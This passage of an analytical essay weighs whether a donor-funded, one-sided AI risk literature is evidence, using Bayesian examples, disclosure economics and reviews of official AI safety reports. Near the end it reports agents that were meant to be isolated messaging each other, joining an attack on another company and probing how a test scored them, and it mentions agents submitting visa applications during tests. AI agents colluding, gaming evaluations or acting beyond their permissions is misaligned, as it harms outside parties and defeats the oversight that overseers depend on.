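Neutral researchers with secure salaries did much to end the older disputes. Barnes and Bero could compare authors with and without industry ties because 75 of the 106 reviews they studied were by authors without them. Their study would be hard to repeat for AI because donors who already feared AI paid for the best-known long reports on the chance of catastrophe, and hardly any comparable reports exist from authors without such funding. The superforecasters come closest to being a neutral group, but they mostly gave numbers and short explanations.

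University professors fill some of the gap, although large technology companies fund many of the computer scientists among them. These professors could still judge AI risk fairly, and the funding might bias them in either direction, depending on which company it came from. A better test would be to pay researchers with no ties to the donors or the companies to assess the argument, choosing them before asking their opinion and promising to publish whatever they conclude.

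## Does the amount written on one side say anything about who is right?

The superforecasters paid to study AI risk mostly produced numbers and short explanations, so a reader who wants the full argument for AI risk has to judge it from writing mostly by people who already accept it. The amount of that writing is some evidence that they are right. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the same imbalance would be if the argument were wrong, a probability nobody can look up.

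### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule states how far a new observation should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the AI risk argument is sound, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a one-sided literature would be 90% likely if the argument were sound and 20% likely if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 20, or 4.5, so the odds become 4.5 to 9 and the reader should now put the chance at 33%.

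If donors and the motivation gap would have produced a one-sided literature 80% of the time even for an unsound argument, the ratio falls to 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 9, and the probability rises only from 10% to 11%. The table gives the results for other values and for a reader who starts at 50%.

| Chance of a one-sided literature if the argument is unsound | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief becomes | A 50% belief becomes |
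|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 20% | 69% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 60% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 11% | 53% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 50% |

The lower rows look more realistic. In the invented example of 1,000 readers, the worried side wrote more even when only one reader in a hundred found its case convincing. But an unsound argument could also have failed by putting off able researchers or by losing badly to the critics who did reply. A 60% to 80% chance that the worried side would write more even if its argument were unsound seems reasonable, so the volume of writing should raise a 10% belief by one to four percentage points.

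The donors' conviction is also evidence, because a sound argument is more likely than an unsound one to persuade a careful rich person. Suppose a sound argument would have persuaded enough donors 60% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. Their conviction would then be 1.5 times as likely if the argument was sound. Once those donors were convinced, hundreds of reports were likely to follow whether or not they were right, so the reports add almost no further evidence. A reader who treats the donors' conviction, the number of reports, and the number of people working in the field as separate evidence counts much the same fact three times.

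### A coin and a speaker who chooses

Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the worried side, illustrates this problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky asks how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

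He answers that the odds that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Each head doubles those odds and each tail halves them, so we can work them out for particular speakers.

| How the speaker chose what to say | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Chose those three flips before looking, and would have reported tails too | 89% |
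| Looked at all ten, then named three heads at random, as he does whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Named every head there was | 6% |

The speaker in the middle row tells the truth and gives three real pieces of evidence, but they are weak evidence because he would probably have found three whichever side the coin favoured. A coin that favours heads gives at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and a coin that favours tails does so 70% of the time. In the bottom row, the same sentence implies that the other seven flips were tails, which is strong evidence for the opposite conclusion.

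Yudkowsky's companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, tells the same story with people. One of two boxes holds a diamond, and imperfect signs, such as a blue stamp, suggest which one. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. That conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. A curious person would list all the signs for both boxes before writing down a probability, and that probability would be evidence about where the diamond is.

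Carlsmith's report looks more like the work of the curious person, since he spent much of it on reasons why things might go well. But a collection of reports can mislead even when every author is curious. Suppose 100 honest people examine the boxes, 30 conclude that the diamond is in box B, and box B's owner pays those 30 to publish. A newcomer finds 30 careful, truthful reports for box B and hardly anything for box A. Nobody wrote the bottom line first, and the imbalance comes entirely from which people were paid to publish.

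Imagining unwritten counterarguments can become an excuse for ignoring anything unwelcome, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against that. A skeptic who has followed the debate for years already knows the best arguments on their own side. When an Open Philanthropy report makes a good point, they have no reason to imagine further arguments and should respond to the point itself. Someone who has heard only one side, and only recently, does have reason to be wary.

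The essay advises that newcomer to listen to the opponents too. It claims that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes, after which they know the theory is solid. One reader commented that he found this an effective shortcut, because if the case against something is flaky, "that was probably the best it could do". The shortcut works on creationists because they try very hard to make their case. titotal's Emily followed this advice and misjudged how strong the skeptics' case was, because most people who could have made it had never written it down.

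### When a weak argument counts against its own side

The quality of a side's best arguments is better evidence of who is right than the number of arguments it has. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies to Yudkowsky that making a convincing case for something false is usually difficult, so if a hired arguer with ordinary resources succeeds, that is weak evidence that the claim is true. The more money and time a side has, the weaker this evidence becomes, because a large enough budget can make many false claims sound convincing.

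The same reasoning means that a mediocre argument from a well-funded side should lower your confidence in its claim, even if the argument is valid. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* explains this by treating the strength of each argument for a claim as a random draw from a bell curve. The curve has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.5 if the claim is true or −0.5 if it is false. Suppose you start at 50% and see one argument of strength 1. If you found it by chance, your belief should rise to 73%. If somebody showed you the strongest of ten arguments, it should fall to 15%, because the best of ten would usually be much stronger if the claim were true.

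Readers can use the difference in funding to judge how much a weakness in an argument matters. After hundreds of millions of dollars in funding, the best argument for AI risk ought to be very good, so any remaining gap is some evidence against it. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that a disaster would grow until nearly all of humanity lost power, still depends mostly on judgment, though the field has had years to improve on it. A sloppy skeptical blog post is little evidence against skepticism, because its author may have spent only one evening on it.

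The calculation has limits because it assumes that people present their strongest argument, and advocates often choose the one they expect to spread. It also assumes that a true claim always has a strong argument available. If the danger is real but hard to demonstrate in advance, as ozone depletion was until 1985, funding would not have produced the demonstration.

### What economists say about interested speakers

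A reader doesn't always need neutral sources. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who earns more the more a customer buys. The salesman knows several facts about the product and can withhold any of them, but he can't lie, perhaps because the law forbids it or the customer can test the product. Milgrom proved that if the customer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant.

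Suppose products are rated from one to five stars and only the seller knows the rating. A seller with a five-star product will say so. Customers then know that any seller who keeps quiet has at most four stars, so sellers with four-star products speak up to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to three stars and then two, until only sellers with one-star products stay silent. If customers assume the worst about silent sellers, they learn every product's rating, even though the sellers only want to make sales.

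Milgrom then supposed that the customer has time for only some of the facts. The salesman can report the most favourable ones that fit, and the customer can conclude little about the rest except that none is better than the weakest one reported.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a shrewd reader who understands the subject and knows what the speakers want may not need competition between speakers. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed reader, but it helps a great deal when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, and can then even remove the need for shrewdness and prior knowledge. In other situations the reader needs both competing speakers and sophisticated skepticism.

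Most of the helpful conditions fail for AI risk:

| Condition | Does it hold for AI risk? |
|---|---|
| Speakers can omit facts but not misstate them | Mostly for measurements. Nobody can verify a probability such as Carlsmith's 40% |
| The reader can tell when someone is holding something back | No. Abandoned papers and rejected grant applications are usually invisible |
| The reader knows what each speaker wants | Partly. The big donors state their fears openly, but AI companies want voters and investors to believe different things |
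| The reader has time for all of it | No. Three conferences alone have published more than 2,000 safety papers since 2019 |
| Opposed speakers both have a reason to speak | No. Skeptics have little reason to, and the companies mostly argue about regulation |

Even when the conditions hold, people are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of the game. The players with private information disclosed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, and nobody gets that kind of feedback on guesses about human extinction.

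People can also read too much into silence. The salesman's silence is suspicious because he earns a commission and would speak if he had anything good to say. A philosophy lecturer who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched has no such incentive and may be busy with other work, so the lecturer's silence doesn't show that skeptics have no case. Silence from AI companies is more suspicious, since they have the money and the motive to commission a thorough argument that their products can't escape control. But it is only mildly suspicious, because they also have reasons not to commission one, including that opponents would attack it because of who paid for it.

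Adding a second set of paid speakers wouldn't necessarily help either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* analyses speakers who must pay to disclose what they know. Under some conditions, each speaker discloses less when the others disclose more, and additional speakers can leave the reader worse off. Long reports are expensive to produce, so this could happen in the AI risk debate, but there are probably far too few funded skeptics to discourage worried authors from writing.

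### Ten reports and one premise

Suppose a careful report on AI risk is twice as likely to exist if the argument is sound as if it is not. One such report raises a 10% belief to 18%. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the belief above 99%, but it would be absurd to be that confident because of ten reports that all rest on the same idea about why machines would seek power. If the last nine only repeat the first, they are equally likely to exist whether or not the argument is sound, so the belief stays at 18%. If each of the nine adds a little new thinking, and so is 1.05 times as likely to exist if the argument is sound, the belief reaches 26%.

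Several of the same people commented on Carlsmith's and Davidson's reports, and Davidson built on Cotra's framework, so a sensible reader counts separate reasons rather than documents. A tenth essay on why a machine would resist being switched off adds nothing to that count, but Flint's argument from rapid shifts in power does because it doesn't depend on self-improving machines.

Repeating a claim adds stronger evidence when the person repeating it has checked it. Someone who rebuilt Davidson's model and got the same answer would rule out coding errors, but not mistaken assumptions. Repetition by skeptics can also add little, since a hundred posts comparing AI risk to science fiction amount to one short, fairly weak argument.

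### Who wrote it, and can you check it?

If you can check an argument, it is a mistake to reject it because of who paid for it. Anybody can multiply Carlsmith's six probabilities and get 5.1%, and the result would be the same even if Moskovitz had paid for the work. *The Bottom Line* gives a similar example: if a brilliant hired arguer mentions that the sun is out, you should still conclude that it is probably day.

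When readers can't check a claim, they rely on the author's judgment, so it matters how the author came to write it. Most readers can't check whether 40% is a good number for Carlsmith's third premise, and the people who know enough to argue about it disagree. Discounting it somewhat because Open Philanthropy hired people who already took AI risk seriously is like discounting the opinion of a surveyor recommended by the seller of a house. The discount should be largest for a report's judgments and zero for its arithmetic, and the published data needs only a quick check of its source.

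Doctors don't seem to discount this way even when told who paid. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, researchers showed Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of a made-up antipsychotic drug. Mentioning industry funding didn't change how credible or clinically relevant they found the results, although they were more critical when the result was positive. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. Sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor, so the doctors should probably have adjusted a little. Naming the donor at the end of every AI risk report would be good practice, but it might not change how anyone reads the report.

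A field's request for more money is also weak evidence that it needs more. Some skeptics argue that people in most research areas think their own area deserves a larger share, so outsiders can't routinely believe them. If 95% of fields that need more money ask for it, and so do 90% of those that don't, the request has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. The same goes for a chief executive who tells shareholders that AI needs more data centres.

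Defenders of AI safety reply that pay can't explain the researchers' views. Paul Christiano, for example, could have earned more elsewhere, and he spent some of his own money on other people's research. That shows he was sincere, which most skeptics don't dispute, but sincere people in every field overestimate their field's importance. Readers can discount a researcher's request for money, but if the researcher gives a reason they can check, the reason is still worth checking.

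One defender asked the skeptics what people should do if they lack the knowledge to judge the arguments themselves.

### titotal's remedies

titotal's answer is a set of ways to compensate for the motivation gap, and he admits that some of them would benefit him and other critics personally.

If one side has a hundred full-time advocates, a reader should ask how good the other side's case would be if it had a hundred too. titotal calls this "a tough mental exercise", but readers can imagine whatever they like. A committed skeptic will picture a hundred brilliant rebuttals, and a worried reader will picture a hundred people failing to find a flaw.

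Work by skeptics who were paid or had secure positions gives some evidence of what a larger skeptical literature would contain. Thorstad's paper against runaway self-improvement, written with an institute's support, identified several serious obstacles but did not prove it impossible. Most of the six winning essays in Open Philanthropy's contest weakened one part of the argument for AI risk. If these examples are typical, a fully staffed skeptical side would probably weaken many steps of the argument without refuting it as a whole.

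titotal wants readers to be more forgiving of critics' hostility and to pick out their usable arguments. If two articles were equally good, he would give extra attention to the skeptical one because it is rarer. He observed that a rude article got far more replies than Thorstad's polite one, so paying more attention to good skeptical work would give skeptics a reason to write carefully. It would also take little effort.

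But how much attention readers give each side has to stay separate from how much they believe it, because reading ten essays from each side doesn't make the evidence balanced. The quality of the promoted work also matters a lot. If a forum promotes a weak skeptical essay as the best of its kind, readers may reasonably conclude that the skeptics have nothing better and become more worried about AI risk than they were.

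The best of titotal's remedies is to pay people chosen without regard to their views, because this removes the filter instead of asking readers to correct for it. His example is the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruited superforecasters and paid them to study AI. Choosing people this way is like choosing which three flips to report before seeing how they land, so the listener can give each reported head its full weight.

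Somebody still has to decide who is suitable. A record of good forecasts over a few years is a sensible qualification, but that skill may not carry over to a question about the next century, and requiring such a record excludes most people who understand machine learning in depth. People can also drop out, as half the experts in the 2022 tournament did. If people who find the subject silly leave early, or people who find it frightening tire of arguing with them and leave, the remaining group is again selected partly by opinion.

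### Correcting too much

titotal warns against concluding that the less motivated side must be right. A more common mistake is probably to apply the right correction twice. A reader who went from 10% to 33% because there was so much to read, and who then learns about the donors, should go back to about 11%. Ending up at 3% would mean treating the donors as evidence against the argument, when all they did was make the volume uninformative.

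A reader who lowers their belief in the argument for AI risk from 10% to 1% because the literature is large and one-sided must think such a literature is about eleven times as likely to appear when the argument is unsound as when it is sound. Hardly any skeptic would defend that, because it implies that the worried side would be expected to write less if it were right.

People also tend to apply these discounts to one side only. A reader who discounts Carlsmith's arguments because of his employer should do the same to LeCun's because of his years at Meta, and perhaps to those of titotal, who says he writes partly for fun and partly because some effective altruists annoy him. Any of the three could still be right about AI. A reader who discounts every worried author and no skeptic is probably using the funding to justify an opinion they already held.

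### Evidence that doesn't need an essay

A better way to deal with a one-sided literature is to give more weight to evidence that would look the same whoever paid for it.

Experiments that other people can repeat are the most obvious kind of evidence that doesn't depend on who produced or funded it. When titotal found a problem in the code behind *AI 2027*, it didn't matter that he was a skeptic or that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the project, because anybody could run the code. The same is true of testing whether an AI model resists being shut down, if outsiders can use the same model. Donors still influence which experiments happen, and a field that only looks for bad behaviour will find more of it. Repeating an experiment also shows only what a system does under test conditions, not how often it does the same in ordinary use or what a much more capable system would do.

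Forecasts that have come due are useful because no one can revise them to suit a funder. Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress, so people who expected slow progress from 2020 onward have reason to trust that expectation less. But forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to how much they worried about the long term, so a good record so far doesn't show whose views on extinction to believe.

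Disclosures against interest are statements the speaker would rather not have had to make. One example is OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, about an attack its own agents carried out on another company in July. If a company whose agents did this would admit it half the time, and a company whose agents did not would claim it one time in a thousand, the admission is 500 times as likely when the attack happened as when it did not. That ratio would raise a reader's probability that the attack happened from 1% to 83%. The ratio for hundreds of essays is 1.1 to 1.5.

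OpenAI wasn't entirely free to stay silent, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. This makes the admission weaker evidence of OpenAI's honesty, but no less believable. It also makes a lack of such reports weak evidence of safety, because the public may hear mainly about incidents that outsiders notice.

METR published its own account the same month, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A skeptic can no longer say that AI systems never cooperate to break rules on their own initiative. But METR also thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them, which is very different from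 seeking power over people.

Even this evidence settles little about extinction, as we can see by applying it to Carlsmith's premises. A worried reader might say that the attack makes unintended behaviour look harder to prevent, and raise his third premise from 40% to 60%, which would raise his total from 5.1% to 7.7%. A skeptic might note that people traced the attack within nine days of its start and moved to contain it, and lower his fifth premise from 40% to 30%. Making both changes gives a total of 5.8%. Both readers would accept every fact in the two reports and still disagree about what people would do if a far more capable system were causing a trillion dollars of damage.

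## Can government-sponsored reports correct a one-sided literature?

Few readers have time to rerun code and check old forecasts, so governments sponsor synthesis reports, in which an appointed panel of experts does this for them and sums up the research on a question. A good panel weighs arguments by quality, so the hundredth essay that repeats a premise should count for almost nothing, whoever paid for it. But a panel can only weigh arguments that someone has written down, and skeptics have written little at length.

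### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, is the usual model. It does no research of its own. Its member governments elect a Bureau of scientists and approve the outline of each report. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses among them, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). The Bureau can also pick experts known for their publications. It looks for a mix of regions and scientific views among the authors, who volunteer their time. For the sixth assessment, it selected 743 people from about 2,827 nominations.

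Experts comment on the first draft, and governments join them for the second. According to a companion fact sheet from the IPCC (2024), there are hundreds of reviewers, and separate Review Editors check that the authors address every substantive comment. Anyone who claims relevant expertise can review the drafts, and the IPCC publishes all the comments and replies afterwards. Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists.

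The IPCC instructs authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support. Authors also use fixed terms for probabilities, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 1% or less. They rate confidence separately, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

Governments sometimes use the approval stage to protect their interests. *Governmental Approval*, a study of this stage, reports that oil-producing countries have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" to divert attention from the main causes of climate change. Scientists still trust the resulting reports, largely because thousands of researchers with secure salaries had already measured temperatures, ice and gases. If the measurements had shown no warming, many of those researchers would have published that too.

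### Who writes the AI report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The first edition of that account, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026.

The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, to chair the project. Britain owns the copyright, and nine staff of its AI Security Institute run the secretariat with five people from Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded. So Britain evidently bears much of the cost.

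Bengio had already taken a side by signing both the call for a six-month pause and the public warning about extinction in 2023. Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute were among the first donors to LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI. He had stated his views two years earlier, so the donations can't explain them, but the chair of the official report does share donors with those who argue that AI is dangerous.

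Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the second edition. The United States is not among them, although American companies build most of the leading models. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the text. Governments cannot strike out phrases, as they can try to do with an IPCC summary, but they also don't have to accept the conclusions.

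The second edition drew on a much wider range of opinion than any single donor has assembled. It lists 33 writers besides Bengio. Eighteen give a university or academic research institute as their affiliation, and at least eight work for organisations that specialise in AI safety or extreme risks. The 33 include Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds, and Sayash Kapoor, the clearest skeptic among them. Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of catastrophe. Ben Garfinkel and Eli Lifland, who had given Carlsmith estimates of 0.4% and about 30%, commented informally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers.

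The writers considered work published before December 2025, including preprints, company documents, modelling exercises and theoretical analysis as well as peer-reviewed studies. They acknowledged that evidence about future risks is more limited than evidence about present ones.

### How it words the dispute

Both editions describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no easy way for people to regain it. According to the first edition, some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw it as "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity".

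In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues divide experts into only two groups, those who consider such scenarios implausible and those who consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". This wording puts someone who expects catastrophe in the same group as someone who gives it a 2% chance. It also leaves out how many experts belong to each group.

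Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but their discussion of loss of control gives no probability. They could have used published estimates. The table shows four of these in the IPCC's likelihood terms, although the estimates don't all describe the same event or period.

| Whose estimate of catastrophe | Probability | IPCC term |
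|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Median AI expert, 2022 tournament | 3% | Extremely unlikely |
| Median worried expert, 2023 collaboration | 20% | Unlikely |
| Nate Soares, reviewing Carlsmith | 77% or more | Likely |

The numbers are more useful than the IPCC's words, which would make a one-in-five chance of catastrophe sound reassuring. Unlike the second edition, the numbers show that the dispute is mostly among people who think a catastrophe will probably not happen but whose estimates of the odds differ by a factor of 50.

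### A sample of its sources

The reference list marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk but has no mark for work funded by philanthropists, so readers can adjust for company funding but not for philanthropic funding.

The table gives a rough count of 57 consecutive references by their authors' organisations, counting each work once. Most of these references support the section on loss of control. The Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and AI Impacts have all taken grants from the big AI safety donors.

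| Kind of source | Works |
|---|---|
| At least one author from those four groups | 12 |
| Marked as an AI company's work | 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| Cited for the view that catastrophe is implausible | 4 |
| All others, including much university research | 32 |

The first figure is a minimum, because some university authors have grants from the same donors. One study in the last row appears on Anthropic's website but has no asterisk. The Security Institute helps run the report and also wrote at least four of its sources.

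Four small organisations account for a fifth of the references. That is a large share, but it matters less than it seems to because most of these works report experiments that other researchers can repeat, such as tests of whether a model notices that it is being evaluated.

The writers' choice of sources matters more where they set out the disagreement about extinction. They cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible. One is a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio as first author and four of the report's senior advisers among his co-authors. They cite four works for the view that extinction is implausible, but two of them, *AI Risk Skepticism* and the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, are by people who mostly reject that view. Carina Prunkl, one of the second edition's two lead writers, co-wrote the Swoboda paper.

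The other two are a study of how people talk about AI hype and an article in a medical ethics journal. Neither is a technical analysis of whether people could control advanced AI. The sentence doesn't cite Thorstad's paper on self-improvement or *AI as Normal Technology*, even though one author of that essay helped write the report and the other advised on it.

A policymaker who followed these references looking for the best skeptical case would therefore find two papers arguing that that case is weak. Better choices were available, so the shortage of skeptical writing is only part of the explanation. But the better choices are few, and neither of these two covers the whole AI risk argument.

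### What a fair panel would miss

An unbiased panel could still give the wrong answer if nobody had written down part of the evidence. Suppose there are sound reasons to halve two of Carlsmith's six probabilities, the 40% for how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power and the 40% for whether a disaster would grow until people lost control for good. Someone has published the reasons for the first change, but the person who could have explained the second took a job in banking and never wrote the argument down. A fair panel would lower Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5.1% to 2.6%, when the right figure would be 1.3%, and neither the panel nor its readers could tell that an argument was missing.

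Relying on published work can also lead a report to understate danger. If an AI company blocked a paper showing that a safeguard fails, the report's writers would rate the safeguard too highly. Including skeptics among the writers helps a little, since they may know of unpublished objections, but the report is supposed to rest on work that readers can look up.

The writers could say where the literature is thin. The second edition lists evidence gaps for each risk, and for loss of control these include too little detailed threat modelling and too little work on uncertainty. It could also have said that hardly anyone has published a full case for the low estimates.

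### Objections from both directions

Critics who focus on AI's present harms can object to the report's scope. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the second dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues reply that uncertainty is greatest about these risks and that the UN's panel covers the broader subjects. That is reasonable, but someone who reads only the second edition could easily conclude that governments consider the dropped problems less important.

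The report does not read like advocacy, although a skeptic can object that its scope favours alarm, because a report about dangers will contain more dangers than reassurance. It describes the systems of 2025 as incapable of causing a loss of control, notes that agents often lose track of long tasks, and says it is unclear whether today's odd behaviour foreshadows anything worse.

People worried about AI risk can object to those passages, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the second edition described long autonomous operation as not yet feasible. The writers can fairly answer that people stopped those agents, so the attack was not a loss of control as they define it. But a yearly report will often be out of date in a field that changes this fast. The team tried to shorten the delay with two brief updates in late 2025.

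People worried about AI risk can also complain that the report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose bad rules if they act early or act too late if they wait, and leave the decision to policymakers. Omitting recommendations probably makes it easier for countries with very different policies to support the project.

### The United Nations panel

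The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 over American objections. They serve for three years and are meant to be independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July and plans a fuller one in 2027.

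The UN scientific panel's preliminary report on AI covers subjects from health and farming to child safety and human rights. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, and catastrophe is only a small part of one or two of them. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the panel, said it included findings only if they had broad scientific consensus. Such a rule keeps out weak claims from both sides, but it also excludes minority views that happen to be right, and there is no consensus on extinction to report.

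Bengio is the other co-chair, so the two panels are not independent checks on each other. He said in July that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Most skeptics could agree, because the statement is true whether the chance of such harm is one in a thousand or one in two.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like the UN panel need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and lose authority when they neglect either. Drawing members from every region helps with legitimacy but does little to ensure that anyone on the panel has spent years trying to refute the AI risk argument.

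### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the American effort, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in mid-October that the force had started work, so its findings should arrive in February 2027.

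Officials rather than scientists will write this report. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with three other officials. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and David Sacks will take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Sacks, a former White House adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI. Bessent called warnings about existential risk alarmist the day before Trump announced the task force, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, a list that does not mention researchers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence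 director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The force's goal could also bias its answer. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces Trump's announcement, which gives the force the task of ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". A panel with that task would find it awkward to conclude that the race is the main danger.

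It could produce the first long government document to argue that fears of extinction are exaggerated. Skeptics might not welcome that, because opponents would dismiss the document as the work of an administration that had made up its mind, and might then dismiss independent skeptics too. Four months is also a short time to write a careful argument.

The force may do more good by collecting evidence. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said on 17 October that a priority was deciding how companies report incidents, and that the force was considering mandatory reporting. He cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during tests. A full record of such incidents would help both sides judge how often AI agents misbehave.

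Other governments have interests too. Britain wants AI companies to invest there, and in the foreword to the second edition its minister promises prosperity as well as safety. But Britain also funds an institute to study AI's dangers, and that institute would find it harder to defend its budget if the dangers turned out to be tiny. Conflicting motives are better than motives that all favour one conclusion, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

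### Paying an official team to disagree

A government could correct the imbalance directly by hiring a team to write the strongest case against the AI risk argument. American officials have tried something similar in climate science, with poor results.

In 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, a former Energy Department official, proposed that a "red team" attack a major climate assessment while a "blue team" defended it. Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, took up the idea and suggested televising the debate. Climate scientists objected that peer review already tested their findings and that a staged contest would make a settled question look open. John Kelly, the White House chief of staff, stopped the plan.

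In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had run a fracking services company, picked five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science, including Koonin. They wrote a report of about 150 pages within a few months. The Environmental Protection Agency cited it when proposing to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. More than 85 scientists replied with over 400 pages, accusing the five of selective citation and other errors. Environmental groups sued over how Wright had set up the team, and his department disbanded it that September.

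Wright chose people for their conclusions, had them work in private and used the result to support a policy the administration already wanted. By contrast, Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted the temperature records, led a team at Berkeley that rebuilt them from scratch, partly with money from a Koch foundation. By 2012 he had announced that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it. Funding a skeptic helped settle the question because he was willing to change his mind and published data that others could check.

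The main objection to climate red teams is weaker for AI. Climate skeptics already had think tanks with hundreds of millions of dollars in income, and scientists had measured most of what was in dispute. Skeptics of AI catastrophe have no such institutions, and nobody can measure the chance of an AI takeover. Writing down their case would therefore give readers something they can't find elsewhere.

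An official team would be hired to argue that the danger is small, so its conclusion alone would not be evidence of that. But a panel such as Bengio's could judge the argument, and people worried about AI risk would certainly publish replies. To avoid Wright's mistakes, a national academy could choose the authors and publish the report with its reviewers' comments, whether or not ministers liked it. The authors should also be free to report that they found no convincing case.

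Money is not much of an obstacle, since one long report with paid reviewers would cost about $535,000, or roughly 1.5% of the funds of Britain's Alignment Project. The 2023 adversarial collaboration showed that skeptics will work long hours if they are paid and given a deadline. If a skeptic began an 18-month report in January 2027, the AI safety report could cite it in the edition due in early 2029.
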